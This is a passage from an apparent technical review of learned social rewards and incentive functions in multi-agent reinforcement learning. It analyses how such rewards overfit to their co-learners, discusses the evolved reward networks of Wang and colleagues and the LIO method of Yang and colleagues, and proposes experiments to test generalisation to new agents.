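Proportional loss is less reliable, especially when returns are negative. If a reward produces a joint return of −2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with its own recipients and −4 with new ones, the formula gives a loss of −100%, which looks like an improvement. A better denominator is what the reward adds. Let $\bar B$ be the average return of the same recipients when they train without any learned reward. The share of the benefit that disappears is then

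$$\frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D - \bar B}.$$

If recipients in the Prisoner's Dilemma earn −4 without the reward, the whole benefit disappears. In the example with groups A and B, if recipients would earn 9 without the rewards, each reward adds 10 points for its own group and 2 for the other. The benefit therefore falls by 80%, although returns fall by only 42%, from 19 to 11.

The ratio is undefined if a reward adds nothing even for its own group. In a similar case, where two agents score zero with their own partners and with each other's, *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) counts the agents as fully similar. That is reasonable for sorting agents into clusters, but a reward that fails with everyone should count as a failure, not as a reward without overfitting.

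The recipients in the matrix must be able to learn, because swapping rewards would not change policies that have stopped learning. Their starting point also matters, as two earlier invented examples show. In Escape Room, an incentive function had stopped rewarding a recipient that already pulled the lever. In the lever game, a giver had settled on a reward of 1.1 for a recipient whose cost was 1.

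| Recipient | Escape Room, joint return | Lever game, giver's net return |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as trained | 9 | 8.9 |
| Original, reset and trained again | at most 0 | 8.9 |
| New, trained from scratch | at most 0 | 0 (cost of 1.5) |

The incentive function in Escape Room depends on what its recipient has already learned, while the payment in the lever game depends on the kind of recipient. A matrix with only reset recipients would reveal the problem in the lever game but show no gap in Escape Room, where the function fails with every recipient that starts afresh. The test therefore also needs the score with the original, trained recipients.

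One can also group the columns by type. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) does this for policies. Each training method has ten independently trained agents, and each agent plays with 15 partners from every family. Even the diagonal entries come from partners the agents have not met, although the same procedure produced their training partners. Applied to rewards, this design would distinguish a reward that fails with any new recipient from one that fails only with a new kind of recipient.

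The entries of such a matrix are not independent, because one weak policy affects a whole row or column. Testing five rewards on five groups gives 25 numbers, but the sample still contains only five rewards. Wolski and colleagues found three clearly weaker policies among the eight from one implementation. To estimate error, they used each policy in only one pairing with another seed per implementation. The study with cognitively constrained partners repeatedly resampled both agents and partners instead.

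### Reading the reward's output on scripted behaviour

Filling in the matrix takes many training runs. A researcher can instead write simple policies by hand and record the rewards that the frozen reward function gives them, which requires no training. This is easy with the incentive function of Yang and colleagues, which takes the giver's observation and the other agents' actions as input and returns a reward for each of those agents. Yang and colleagues tried it on scripted agents in Cleanup.

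The learned reward function's output is most informative when one adds the game's own reward and compares the totals for different behaviors. In Escape Room, a scripted agent that pulls the lever would get a lower total than one that stays put if the frozen function had stopped rewarding pulls. The comparison can therefore show that a learned reward no longer encourages the intended behavior before anyone trains a new agent. It can also expose errors that do not affect returns, as the hand-made images of Michaud and colleagues did.

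But the test covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to script. Scripts for cleaning and for harvesting apples would not reveal that the learned function also rewards agents for standing idle in the river. *STARC* (2023) makes the general point that checking a learned reward on test data shows only whether it is accurate on similar data, and an agent that optimises the reward will move away from such data.

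Testing with more scripts or recorded trajectories helps, but only partly. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares how a learned reward and the true reward rank a varied set of trajectories. The paper argues for this method because training a policy takes a lot of compute and tests only the behaviour that the learned reward ranks highest. For overfitting, however, the top of the ranking matters most. A reward may rank nearly everything correctly and still put one bad behaviour first, and a capable learner will optimise towards that behaviour.

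Comparing raw outputs can also mislead, because rewards with very different values can lead to the same optimal policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines a distance that ignores such differences, and proves that it limits how much an optimal policy for one reward can lose under the other. *STARC* proposes a related family of distances. Both require a true reward for comparison, which a learned social reward usually lacks. They also concern optimal policies, but learners in a game may reach different equilibria under two equivalent rewards, as Devlin and Kudenko showed with a coordination game.

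### Training fresh learners under the frozen reward

The most direct available test is to train a new agent from scratch on the learned reward. The agent starts with no useful habits, so its behaviour after training depends on what it can learn from the reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found learned rewards that worked for the agents trained alongside them but not for new ones, and argued for using this test more widely.

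A fresh learner can also fail under a sound reward if it learns poorly, so the test needs a control. In Escape Room, one could train the same kind of learner with a hand-written reward of 2 points per lever pull. If it learns to pull the lever under that reward but not under the learned one, the learned reward probably caused the failure.

The length of training can also change the result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new policies trained under frozen, corrected rewards performed close to the optimum in all three single-agent environments tested. In one of them, a glucose monitoring simulation, performance nevertheless deteriorated when training continued for much longer than it had while the reward was being corrected. A test should therefore include some runs longer than the original training.

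Incentive functions are harder to test because the giver's policy can overfit too. In the method of Yang and colleagues, each agent has a policy and an incentive function with separate parameters. If a new recipient does badly, the giver's policy may have overfitted, for instance by going to the door too early for a slower partner. Training a new policy for the giver as well, while keeping the incentive function frozen, would help show whether the policy or the incentive function is responsible.

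The number of agents that have an intrinsic reward also affects the result, as it did for the guilty agents of Hughes and colleagues. The matrix therefore has separate columns for groups in which every fresh learner has the reward and groups in which only one does, because success in one case does not imply success in the other.

### Placing finished agents among strangers

The most common test of generalisation in multi-agent learning takes trained agents, keeps their policies fixed, and has them play with co-players they have never met. An intrinsic reward acts only during training, so the test measures its effect together with those of the agent's network, learning algorithm and training partners. An agent with a badly fitted reward can still do well if its policy is flexible, and a rigid policy can lead to poor results even when the reward is good.

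*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known test of this kind. Melting Pot contains 21 games, including versions of Cleanup and Harvest, and more than 80 test scenarios. Each scenario keeps a game's rules and map but fills some of the player slots with held-out co-players, called the background population. The agents under test may practise the game without limit, but never with that population, and they do not learn during the test.

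The designers trained the background agents to behave in particular ways. One in Clean Up, for example, cleans only if others are cleaning. In some scenarios, the agents under test are the majority and must cope with a few unfamiliar background agents. In others, they are the minority and must adapt to how the background agents behave. In another type of scenario, every player is a copy of the same agent, which reveals policies that rely on others to do part of the work.

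Leibo and colleagues trained groups with three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version in which the group shared its reward. Overall, the prosocial agents did worse in the test scenarios. In two coordination games, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, prosocial agents trained with two of the algorithms scored about as well as the selfish ones in training, but closer to random play with unfamiliar co-players. They had met only cooperators in training and learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

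The lower scores have other causes as well. Some prosocial agents had not learned the game well to begin with, which is a common problem with shared rewards. The main score also counts only the returns of the agents under test, so it leaves out the gains to the background populations, which earned more on average with prosocial agents than with selfish ones.

For learned rewards, the result is mainly a warning against blaming the reward on the basis of test scores alone. The prosocial reward was a fixed rule that the researchers chose in advance, so it could not have overfitted to any co-player. The agents became exploitable because of the partners they had trained with.

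*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to language-model agents. Concordia is a text-based simulation in which agents describe what they want to do and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. Twenty-five teams submitted agents to a contest in late 2024, which covered five kinds of situation, such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between villages. All the agents used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote the surrounding code for memory, reasoning and planning.

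The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers evaluated the agents on 14 held-out scenarios with unfamiliar co-players. On a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest, the average was 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for abilities such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

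A final round among the five highest-rated agents and the baseline shows how much a ranking can depend on the co-players. The agent that had come first in the main evaluation came last by the same rating method, below the baseline, and the agent that had come fourth won. These ratings are noisy when agents are close in ability, and other ranking methods put the former leader fourth.

Several teams reported that their agents scored much better on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones, which Smith and colleagues considered a possible sign of overfitting. But the held-out scenarios also changed the place, the time and the number of players, so new co-players may not be the only cause of the drop. Melting Pot isolates the effect of new co-players better because it keeps the game the same. The Concordia scores also come from a small 2024 model, so they are weak evidence of what current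 models can do.

Neither evaluation isolates the reward function. Melting Pot compared individual rewards with a fixed rule for sharing them, and the contest compared programs built around one language model, not learned social rewards. Researchers could use Melting Pot to test rewards by training groups that differ only in their frozen reward and then placing them among the same strangers. Any difference between the groups would then come from the reward, though possibly only indirectly, because the reward had given the agents a narrower range of partners to learn from, as the shared reward did in Stag Hunt.

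## How does separating reward learning from policy learning help?

Reward learning can be separated from policy learning in several ways, and these protect against different causes of overfitting. In the best-known experiment, Wang and colleagues (2019) evolved reward networks and policies in separate populations. Their method produced cooperation in two difficult games, but the experiment does not show whether the separation prevented overfitting.

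### Four kinds of separation

The simplest approach is to give the policy and the reward function separate parameters, as Yang and colleagues did. This alone does little to prevent overfitting, because each set of parameters can still adapt to the current state of the other.

With separate timescales, the policies learn for a long time before the reward changes, so the outer process updates the reward based on more of its eventual effect on their behavior. But if the same policies learn every time, the reward can still become fitted to them. In the lever game, 1.1 remains the best payment for a recipient with a cost of 1, however long that recipient learns.

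With separate populations of reward functions and policies, the outer process keeps changing which ones work together. Each reward function's score is then an average over many policies, so one that suits only a single policy gains little. A reward function can still overfit to anything that all the policies in the population share.

With separate learners, new policies train from scratch under each candidate reward. The reward therefore has to work from the start of training, without the help of behavior that policies learned under earlier rewards. The drawback is the amount of computation, since every candidate needs at least one complete training run. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes such a two-level scheme, with evolution at the outer level, as very computationally intensive.

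Wang and colleagues used separate parameters, timescales and populations for reward learning and policy learning, but not separate learners. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) traces the older idea of evolving rewards to work from 1991 in which agents inherited their rewards as part of a process that evolved their behaviour.

### The evolved reward network

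In the method of Wang and colleagues, agent $i$ learns from

$$r_i = r_i^E + \mathbf{v}^{\mathsf T}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{W}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}\big),$$

where $r_i^E$ is its extrinsic reward and the second term is its intrinsic reward. The vector $\mathbf{f}_i$ contains one number for each of the five players, with the agent's own number first. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The network has two hidden units, so $\mathbf{W}$ contains ten weights, and $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ contain two each.

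A function with 14 parameters cannot store much about individual policies. It also receives no information about the map or anyone's actions, so it could not, for example, reward an agent for standing in the river. The small size and narrow input probably limit overfitting somewhat, regardless of how the network learns.

Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of input. The retrospective features are running totals of recent reward, as in the inequity-aversion formula:

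$$f_{ij} = e_j^t = 0.975\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^{E,t}.$$

An apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps. The prospective features instead use each player's value estimate, which is the player's prediction of its own future extrinsic reward.

Wang and colleagues used population-based training for the outer process, with a population of 50 agents. This method regularly compares the agents and replaces weak ones with slightly altered copies of strong ones, while all of them continue to learn. A copied policy kept everything the original had learned. Mutations changed the learning rate and the strength of exploration by 20%, and the reward network's weights by 0.1 in either direction. Population-based training remains in use, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for finding useful roles in groups of language-model agents.

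### One episode with a shared reward network

In the main version of the method, policies and reward networks belong to different populations. At the start of each episode, the training system randomly draws five policies and one reward network. All five players use that network, but each computes its intrinsic reward from its own point of view.

Suppose one player in Cleanup eats an apple, which raises its running total in every player's features. If the network's output increases with that total, all five players receive some intrinsic reward, including any player cleaning the river, so the cleaner is rewarded within a few steps. Each policy learns from its own extrinsic and intrinsic rewards over the 1,000 steps of the episode.

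At the end, each policy receives its own player's points as its score, and the reward network receives the group's total. If the five players earned 60, 50, 40, 0 and 0 points, the policies receive those scores and the reward network receives 150. Intrinsic reward does not count towards either score. Selection among policies therefore still favours those that collect apples for themselves, while selection among reward networks favours those associated with a high group return.

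A single episode has little influence, because each score is a moving average:

$$F^n = 0.999\, F^{n-1} + 0.001\, R^n,$$

where $R^n$ is the return in episode $n$. Evolution also waits for 4 million agent steps before it acts, to give each network time to take part in enough episodes. Even if the steps of all five players count separately, that is 800 full episodes. Each policy has a one-in-ten chance of being in any given episode, so over this period a reward network would meet each of the 50 policies about 80 times, usually in different groups.

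After the waiting period, policies compete only with policies and reward networks only with reward networks. This largely avoids confounded credit, where a reward network spreads because it happens to belong to a skilful agent. Wang and colleagues argued that the changing pairings also forced reward networks "to generalize to a wide range of policies".

### Results in Cleanup and Harvest

Wang and colleagues compared this design with giving each agent its own reward network. An individual network is part of the agent, so evolution copies it along with the policy, based on that agent's own return. They also tested agents with no reward network.

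The other variable was how players were chosen for each game. Random matching chose the five players by chance. Assortative matching ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and put agents of similar rank in the same game. In Cleanup, the ranking depended on how many steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, it depended on how far the agent's return was below the group average, so an agent that had just played badly would also have ranked as cooperative.

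The table summarises the results with retrospective features.

| Matching | Reward network | Group return in Cleanup | Group return in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | Individual | No improvement | Moderate improvement |
| Assortative | None | No improvement | No improvement |
| Assortative | Individual | High | High |
| Random | Shared | About as high | About as high |

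A return of 400 in Harvest is roughly what the group gets if everyone collects apples as fast as possible and the patches die. Assortative matching made no difference without a reward network. Individual reward networks did little without assortative matching, but the two together worked well in both games. The shared network did about as well with random matching, so it did not need information about which agents were cooperative.

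The shared network also affected how the agents treated each other. In Harvest, agents with retrospective features divided the apples very evenly and fined each other less than agents with individual networks did. Equality was generally lower in Cleanup, even when the group did well, and varied more during training.

Prospective features gave worse and less stable results than retrospective ones, although a shared reward network using them still did better than no network. Wang and colleagues suggested that the reward network is of little use until the agents have learned good value estimates. Prospective features also make the reward depend directly on the co-players' learning, because the reward network takes the co-players' value estimates as input. A new learner's estimates are meaningless at first, and agents trained by another method might produce estimates on a different scale. Retrospective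 features depend only on past rewards from the game.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports a related weakness. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose trained agents that estimate how well others are doing, partly from their own value estimates of the others' situations. This helped inequity-averse agents when every agent saw the whole map, but their cooperation collapsed when each saw only a 15 × 15 window, the size Wang and colleagues used. Removing the value estimates partly restored cooperation. Adding them to agents that knew the others' true rewards also destroyed cooperation.

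### What evolved in each game

In the retrospective shared networks for Cleanup, one of the two values in $\mathbf{v}$ ended up close to zero, so only one hidden unit had much effect. Wang and colleagues concluded that it was enough for agents to find it rewarding when others were rewarded. In Harvest, both values were large and had opposite signs.

An invented example shows what two opposite signs make possible. Let $x$ be a weighted sum of the players' recent rewards, and let the intrinsic reward be

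$$u = \max(x, 0) - 2\max(x - 10, 0).$$

This reward rises to 10 when $x$ is 10, then falls to zero when $x$ reaches 20. An agent with this reward benefits when the group eats apples at a moderate rate but not when it eats them too fast. Wang and colleagues similarly suggested that Harvest needed a more complex reward to keep the other agents from taking too many apples, but they did not test this by changing the weights.

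The weights in $\mathbf{W}$ were positive but otherwise arbitrary. Wang and colleagues attributed this to random matching, which created little selection pressure for the weights to specialise. Because the policy in each position could change every episode, a network could not learn to treat any one policy differently. Random matching prevents this narrow form of overfitting, but a reward could still suit the population as a whole and fail with agents from elsewhere.

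### Selfish selection as an explanation

Each individual reward network always stayed with one policy, but selection for selfish behavior is enough to explain the poor results under random matching. Wang and colleagues expected these results because evolutionary theory predicts that individual selection among randomly matched agents will not produce altruism.

Suppose a reward network makes an agent clean the river. In an invented example, the agent gives up 30 apples to do this, and the cleaner river gives each of the five players 20 more. Under random matching, its partners usually do not have such a network, so the agent loses 10 apples overall while the other four each gain 20. The group gains 70, but evolution scores each network by its own agent's return, so the network tends to die out.

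Under assortative matching, five such agents play together. If the effects add up, each gains 100 apples from the cleaning and gives up 30, for a net gain of 70, so the network spreads. With a shared network, all five players also clean, and the network's score goes up by 350. The example therefore reproduces the pattern in the table without assuming overfitting.

The success of individual networks under assortative matching supports this explanation. Those networks also stayed with their policies, and evolution copied the two together, yet the group return was high, so keeping rewards and policies together was not enough to prevent cooperation. It may still have produced rewards that work only with those policies, but the group return during training doesn't measure that.

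Assortative matching could make such a problem worse, because it narrows the range of partners. A reward that evolves only among cooperators is never tested against defectors. The method also requires somebody to measure cooperativeness honestly and decide who plays with whom. In later work, Ren and Zeng let agents in a spatial Prisoner's Dilemma learn which neighbours to interact with, so groups can form through the agents' own choices. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) derives how rules for choosing partners change the partners a learner can expect, and therefore the rewards it learns from. In that analysis, partner selection changes the incentives even for agents with no social reward. Neither study addresses whether a learned reward transfers to new co-players.

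### Did separation prevent overfitting?

Wang and colleagues' claim that separate evolution prevents overfitting is plausible, but their experiments do not test it, for two reasons. The comparison between individual and shared networks changes three things at once:

- Individual networks stay with one policy, while shared networks come from a separate population and keep changing policies.
- Each player has its own reward in one design, and all five players have the same reward in the other.
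- Evolution scores individual networks by one agent's return and shared networks by the group's return.

Any of these changes could have contributed to the better result, and the example above shows that the second and third could be enough. Wang and colleagues also evaluated the rewards only with policies from the population in which they had evolved. They used no held-out co-players or fresh learners, so the gap $\Delta(\eta)$ is unknown for both designs.

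The population may also have been less varied than its size suggests. Population-based training replaces weak policies with copies of strong ones, so after several rounds many of the 50 policies may be closely related. Meeting 50 related policies protects less against overfitting than meeting 50 that learned independently. The policies and rewards also change together. As *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* points out, when agents evolve together, the behaviour of some affects the fitness of others, so the best reward keeps changing too. Separate populations reduce the dependence on any single policy, but the two populations can still overfit to each other.

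Frequent changes of pairing have a less obvious drawback. A reward network affects behaviour mainly through what policies learn, and here each policy learns from many reward networks at once. Wang and colleagues ran 500 games in parallel with five players each, so each of the 50 policies was in about 50 games at a time on average. If there were also 50 reward networks, as their pseudocode implies, each network provided the rewards for only about 2% of a policy's training. Policies carried what they learned from one network into their games with all the others, so a network that led policies to cooperate would have raised its competitors' scores nearly as much as its own.

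The method worked, so something must still have distinguished good reward networks from bad ones. The explanation may be that the agents' policies, unusually, receive the last intrinsic reward as an input, so a reward network can influence behaviour before any learning takes place. For example, a policy might clean more when its intrinsic reward is low. Selection could then favour networks whose output the existing policies can use as a signal. A new learner would have to learn to use that signal, and an agent without this input could not use it at all.

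None of this shows that the evolved rewards overfitted. A new group trained with a single frozen reward network might do better than the original population, because the reward would no longer change from one episode to the next.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A test of the claim would vary only the range of policies that each reward network is paired with. For example, a researcher could divide 50 policies and 50 reward networks into five blocks, each with ten policies and ten networks. In every episode, the five players would come from one block and share one of its reward networks, whose evolutionary fitness would be based on the group's return.

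The reward networks would stay in their block for the whole run in one condition and move to a different block at regular intervals in the other. The policies would have the same range of partners in both conditions, so any difference would come from the pairing of rewards with policies. Longer intervals would also give each network more credit for what policies learn from it. Trying several interval lengths would show whether clear credit trades off against variety.

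The researcher would then freeze the best reward networks from both conditions and test them with the reward-by-recipient matrix. The recipients should include the policies that took part in the evolution, policies from an independent run, and fresh learners. If the networks that moved between blocks lose less of their benefit with new recipients, separation helps prevent overfitting. If both sets of networks do equally well, sharing a reward and scoring it by the group's return may be enough.

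Related reward networks are not independent evidence, even if the final population contains 50 of them. Getting independent evidence would require running the whole procedure several times, each time with newly initialised policies and rewards.

A further condition would test the selfish-selection explanation by giving each agent its own reward network under random matching, as before, but having evolution score the network by the group's return. In the river example, a network that makes its agent clean would then gain 70 points instead of losing 10. If cooperation emerged, the original failure would be due mainly to the individual score. The reverse condition, a shared network scored by individual returns, would be less informative. When all five players have the same network, their average return is one-fifth of the group's total, so both scores rank the networks the same way.

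The researcher should also repeat the main comparison with the intrinsic reward removed from the policies' inputs. This would show whether the evolved network helps only as a reward or also as a signal that the policies use during play.

### Experiments from 2026

Two recent studies are relevant to parts of this question, although neither repeats the 2019 design. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) trained one reward network for all the agents in Harvest, with a group-level objective but no separate populations. The same five policies learned alongside the network throughout training.

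The network learned from comparisons between episodes. If the group did better in episode $x$ than in episode $y$, training adjusted the network to give $x$ a higher total reward. With $s_x$ and $s_y$ as the sums of the predicted rewards, the probability that the network assigns to $x$ being the better episode is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x} + e^{s_y}}.$$

The agents then learned from the predicted rewards instead of the game's own rewards. One version of the method added up the rewards of all five agents in an episode. The other compared individual agents' records, but labelled each record by how well the whole group had done.

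Agents that learned from the game's own reward overharvested and never recovered, while both versions of the learned reward led to stable cooperation. So a learned reward can produce cooperation in Harvest without separate populations. This makes it more plausible that much of what Wang and colleagues found was due to the shared reward and the group-level score. But the comparison is indirect, because the newer method also discards the game's own reward and learns from stored episodes. Caftory and colleagues suggested that the stored episodes may help by preserving information from before the apples ran out.

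They did not test the reward on new agents, though their measurements give some reason to run that test. In the version that added up all the agents' rewards, the network gave a lower reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with four others around it. This difference changed during training, so a new learner trained with the final network would not receive the same sequence of rewards as the original agents. In the version based on single agents, the rewards for the two kinds of apple did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The agents still cooperated, which leaves open whether the final reward alone could lead a new group to cooperate.

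Mohamed and colleagues came closer to using separate learners. They gave their agents fixed formulas for social preferences, such as inequity aversion, and tuned the weights. They trained agents with each candidate setting of the weights on three random seeds and scored that setting by the average result minus the standard deviation, which favours settings that work consistently. They then froze the chosen weights and trained new agents on eight other seeds.

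Most of the chosen settings held up well, but one in Escape Room reached only about half of the best possible return. It used a preference that weighs an agent's own outcome against the average outcome of the others. Tuning had selected a weak concern for others because that was enough on the three tuning seeds. With this weight, pulling the lever still counted as a loss, and cooperation depended on the agents' estimates of future value. This resembles the payment of 1.1 in the lever game, which was just enough for one recipient and too little for another.

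Separate learners therefore help only if there are enough of them. A reward that fails with half of all new learners still has a one in eight chance of succeeding with all three learners it is tested on. If a researcher tries 20 such rewards, the chance that at least one succeeds with all three of its learners is 93%. With ten learners per reward, the chance falls to about 2%.

The eight new seeds also used the same learning algorithm and network design, so they tested new individuals but not new kinds of agent. In another experiment, Mohamed and colleagues kept the weights but gave two of the five agents in Clean Up 2 points for an apple instead of 1. The agents that estimated each other's rewards achieved about the same group return as agents that knew the true rewards, and they shared it more evenly. Measuring overfitting would also require tuning the weights for this mixed group and comparing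 the results with those of the original weights.

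## What happens when incentives are learned while their recipients are still learning?

Wang and colleagues let policies learn for millions of steps before each round of selection among the rewards. In 2020, Yang and colleagues introduced Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), which instead updates an agent's incentive function after every learning step of the recipients. LIO is joint learning because the same agents stay together from the first episode to the last, even though the policy and the incentive function have separate parameters.

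### How LIO works

When one agent rewards another, the recipient's behaviour usually changes only after many episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with what happens later in the same episode, so adding a "give reward" action and training as usual typically gives the rewarding agent no credit for that change.

LIO instead computes how a payment affects what the recipient learns. Agent $i$'s incentive function is a neural network with parameters $\eta_i$. For each of the other agents it outputs a payment between zero and a cap, which was 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in Escape Room and Cleanup. The network cannot impose fines or pay its own agent. Training repeats the following steps:

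1. The agents play an episode, in which each recipient's reward is its extrinsic reward plus the payments it gets.
2. Each recipient $j$ takes one learning step on that total, which changes its policy parameters from $\theta_j$ to $\hat\theta_j$.
3. The agents play a new episode with the updated policies.
4. Each giver works out how different payments in the first episode would have changed its own extrinsic return in the second, and adjusts its incentive function.

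The adjustment in the last step follows the meta-gradient

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{\partial \hat\theta_j}{\partial \eta_i}\right)^{\!\mathsf T}\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial \hat\theta_j}\;-\;\alpha\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \eta_i}.$$

The first factor is the effect of the incentives on what recipient $j$ learned, and the second is the effect of $j$'s new policy on the giver's extrinsic return $J_i$ in the new episode. $L_i$ is the discounted sum of the incentives given in the first episode, and $\alpha$ sets how much that sum counts against the giver.

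The new episode matters because it shows what the incentives achieved. When Yang and colleagues used a single episode for both updates in a version of Escape Room, the giver earned less reward and gave more in incentives than it needed to.

The cost term applies only to the incentive function, because the policy doesn't choose the incentives. Its weight, $\alpha$, is hard to set. If $\alpha$ is too high, the incentives fall to zero before either side has learned what effect they have, and if it is zero, nothing discourages useless incentives.

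LIO also needs the recipients' policy parameters to compute the first factor. A decentralised version estimates these parameters from the recipients' behaviour, and it solved both Escape Room games it was tried on, though more slowly. It still needs the recipients' observations and rewards, and it assumes that the recipients learn by reinforcement learning.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the two players cooperate with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. With the payoffs used throughout, player 1's expected return per round is

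$$V_1 = -2 - p_1 + 2p_2.$$

Each player loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 2 if the other cooperates. The formula has no $p_1 p_2$ term, so neither player's behaviour changes what the other gains by defecting. *D3C* (2020) analyses a game with the same property and points out that methods which anticipate other agents' learning steps still converge to its bad equilibrium. LIO avoids that equilibrium by changing the rewards.

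If player 1 pays $\eta_C$ for cooperation and $\eta_D$ for defection, one learning step of size $\lambda$ changes player 2's probability to

$$\hat p_2 = p_2 + \lambda(\eta_C - \eta_D - 1).$$

Because player 1 gains 2 points per unit of $\hat p_2$, its meta-gradient is $2\lambda$ for $\eta_C$ and $-2\lambda$ for $\eta_D$. Player 1 therefore raises the incentive for cooperation and lowers the incentive for defection, whatever either player is currently doing. Yang and colleagues used this argument to prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation.

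These gradients don't depend on the partner's policy, so in this model the incentive cannot become fitted to it. But the model leaves out what the giver loses by giving the incentive, and it uses the probability of cooperation as the policy parameter, so the recipient responds equally strongly at every probability. With an ordinary neural network policy, the response weakens as the recipient's action becomes more certain, just as the factor $p(1-p)$ shrank in the lever game. The proof therefore doesn't cover the conditions under which an incentive could lose a distinction it had learned.

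In the experiments, where the players also saw the previous round's actions, pairs of LIO agents came close to the best joint return of −2. When a LIO agent played with an ordinary learner, only the ordinary learner cooperated. The ordinary learner can't reward the LIO agent, so nothing makes up for the point that the LIO agent would lose by cooperating.

### Escape Room and payments below the cost

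Groups of two and three LIO agents came close to the best possible returns in Escape Room. LIO agents also solved a five-agent version in which three agents have to pull the lever. Learners with a "give reward" action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs.

The payments looked sensible. Agents that ended up at the lever were paid for pulling it and received almost nothing for other actions. Those that ended up at the door were receiving almost nothing by the end.

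In an asymmetric version of the game, one agent can only stay put or go to the lever, while the other can give it rewards and leave through the door. Yang and colleagues paired an ordinary learner in the first role with a LIO agent in the second, and their combined return quickly approached 9. But the ordinary learner's own reward, including what the LIO agent gave it, averaged between −1 and 0. Moving to the lever carries a 1-point penalty, so the LIO agent's rewards can't have fully offset it on average.

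Yang and colleagues explained that the incentives do not have to stay above 1 throughout training. Early incentives make the recipient likely to pull the lever. As it explores less, it may keep pulling the lever even when doing so no longer benefits it.

If the payments were frozen, a new learner receiving them would lose by pulling the lever, as in the invented Escape Room case. The experiment did not include such a learner, so it shows how the problem can arise but not how large the loss would be.

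Yang and colleagues also tried a giver that learns on a slower timescale. It kept its policy fixed over many of the recipient's episodes, then learned from its average return in separate test episodes. The combined return improved, but much more slowly than with LIO. This method needed a recipient that learns quickly, so they paired it with a simple Q-learner. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the timescale, but it does show why waiting for recipients to learn is unattractive.

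### Cleanup and the missed shots

When two LIO agents played Cleanup, one cleaned the river while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total return approached that of a single controller trained to run both agents.

To see what the incentive function had learned, Yang and colleagues wrote three scripted agents. One moved around in the river without cleaning, one cleaned successfully, and one fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste. At intervals during training, they tested these agents with a Harvester, a LIO agent that ended up mainly collecting apples, and recorded the rewards it gave them.

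After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, the Harvester rewarded successful cleaning significantly more than missed shots. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded misses. Yang and colleagues thought this was likely because its actual partner had by then converged to successful cleaning, so the Harvester "may have 'forgotten' the difference" between hitting and missing. They did not test this explanation separately.

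The conjecture is plausible because if the partner never misses, training contains no misses, so neither part of the meta-gradient acts directly on the reward for missing. If the partner missed occasionally, the cost term would still correct this reward only slightly. In Cleanup, $\alpha$ was only 0.0001, so giving the maximum reward of 2 lowers the giver's objective by 0.0002.

The network's input may have made hits and misses easy to confuse. A separate part of the input indicates which agents fired their beams, but not whether they hit anything. To tell a hit from a miss, the network has to combine this with the image of the map. A simpler rule that rewards any shot gives the same result when the partner always hits.

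The timing also fits. Around episode 30,000, the partner, which had been cleaning consistently, stopped for a while. The Harvester's incentive function was therefore still receiving examples of a partner that failed to clean at about the time it distinguished hits from misses. However, the network's output for misses could have drifted as a side effect of other updates. A direct test would be to make the partner miss at a fixed rate throughout training and check whether the distinction persists.

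Yang and colleagues suggested that incentives can stay correct if agents keep exploring enough, and pointed to the two- and three-agent games of Escape Room, where the incentives did stay correct. The share of random actions fell only to 10% with two agents and 30% with three, compared with 5% in Cleanup. But Escape Room is also a much simpler game, and its penalty for giving incentives had a weight of 1, compared with 0.0001 in Cleanup, so exploration may not be the only reason the incentives stayed correct.

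More exploration also makes agents deviate more often from their intended actions. With 30% random actions and three actions to choose from, an agent that always intends to pull the lever does something else 20% of the time. Exploration mainly exposes the incentive function to more of what its current partner might do, and does not reveal how a recipient with a higher cost or another learning rule would respond.

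The read-out also does not show how badly a new recipient would do. If the Harvester still rewards hits somewhat more than misses, a new recipient might learn to clean anyway. If it rewards both equally, the recipient gets no extra reward for aiming and could collect its reward by firing at clean water.

### A central designer

LIO requires at least one agent that can give the others incentives and has a reason to do so. In MetaGrad, a later version of the method, a central designer gives the incentives instead. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) paired this designer with ordinary learners that cannot give each other incentives. The designer maximizes the agents' total extrinsic reward minus a penalty for the incentives it gives.

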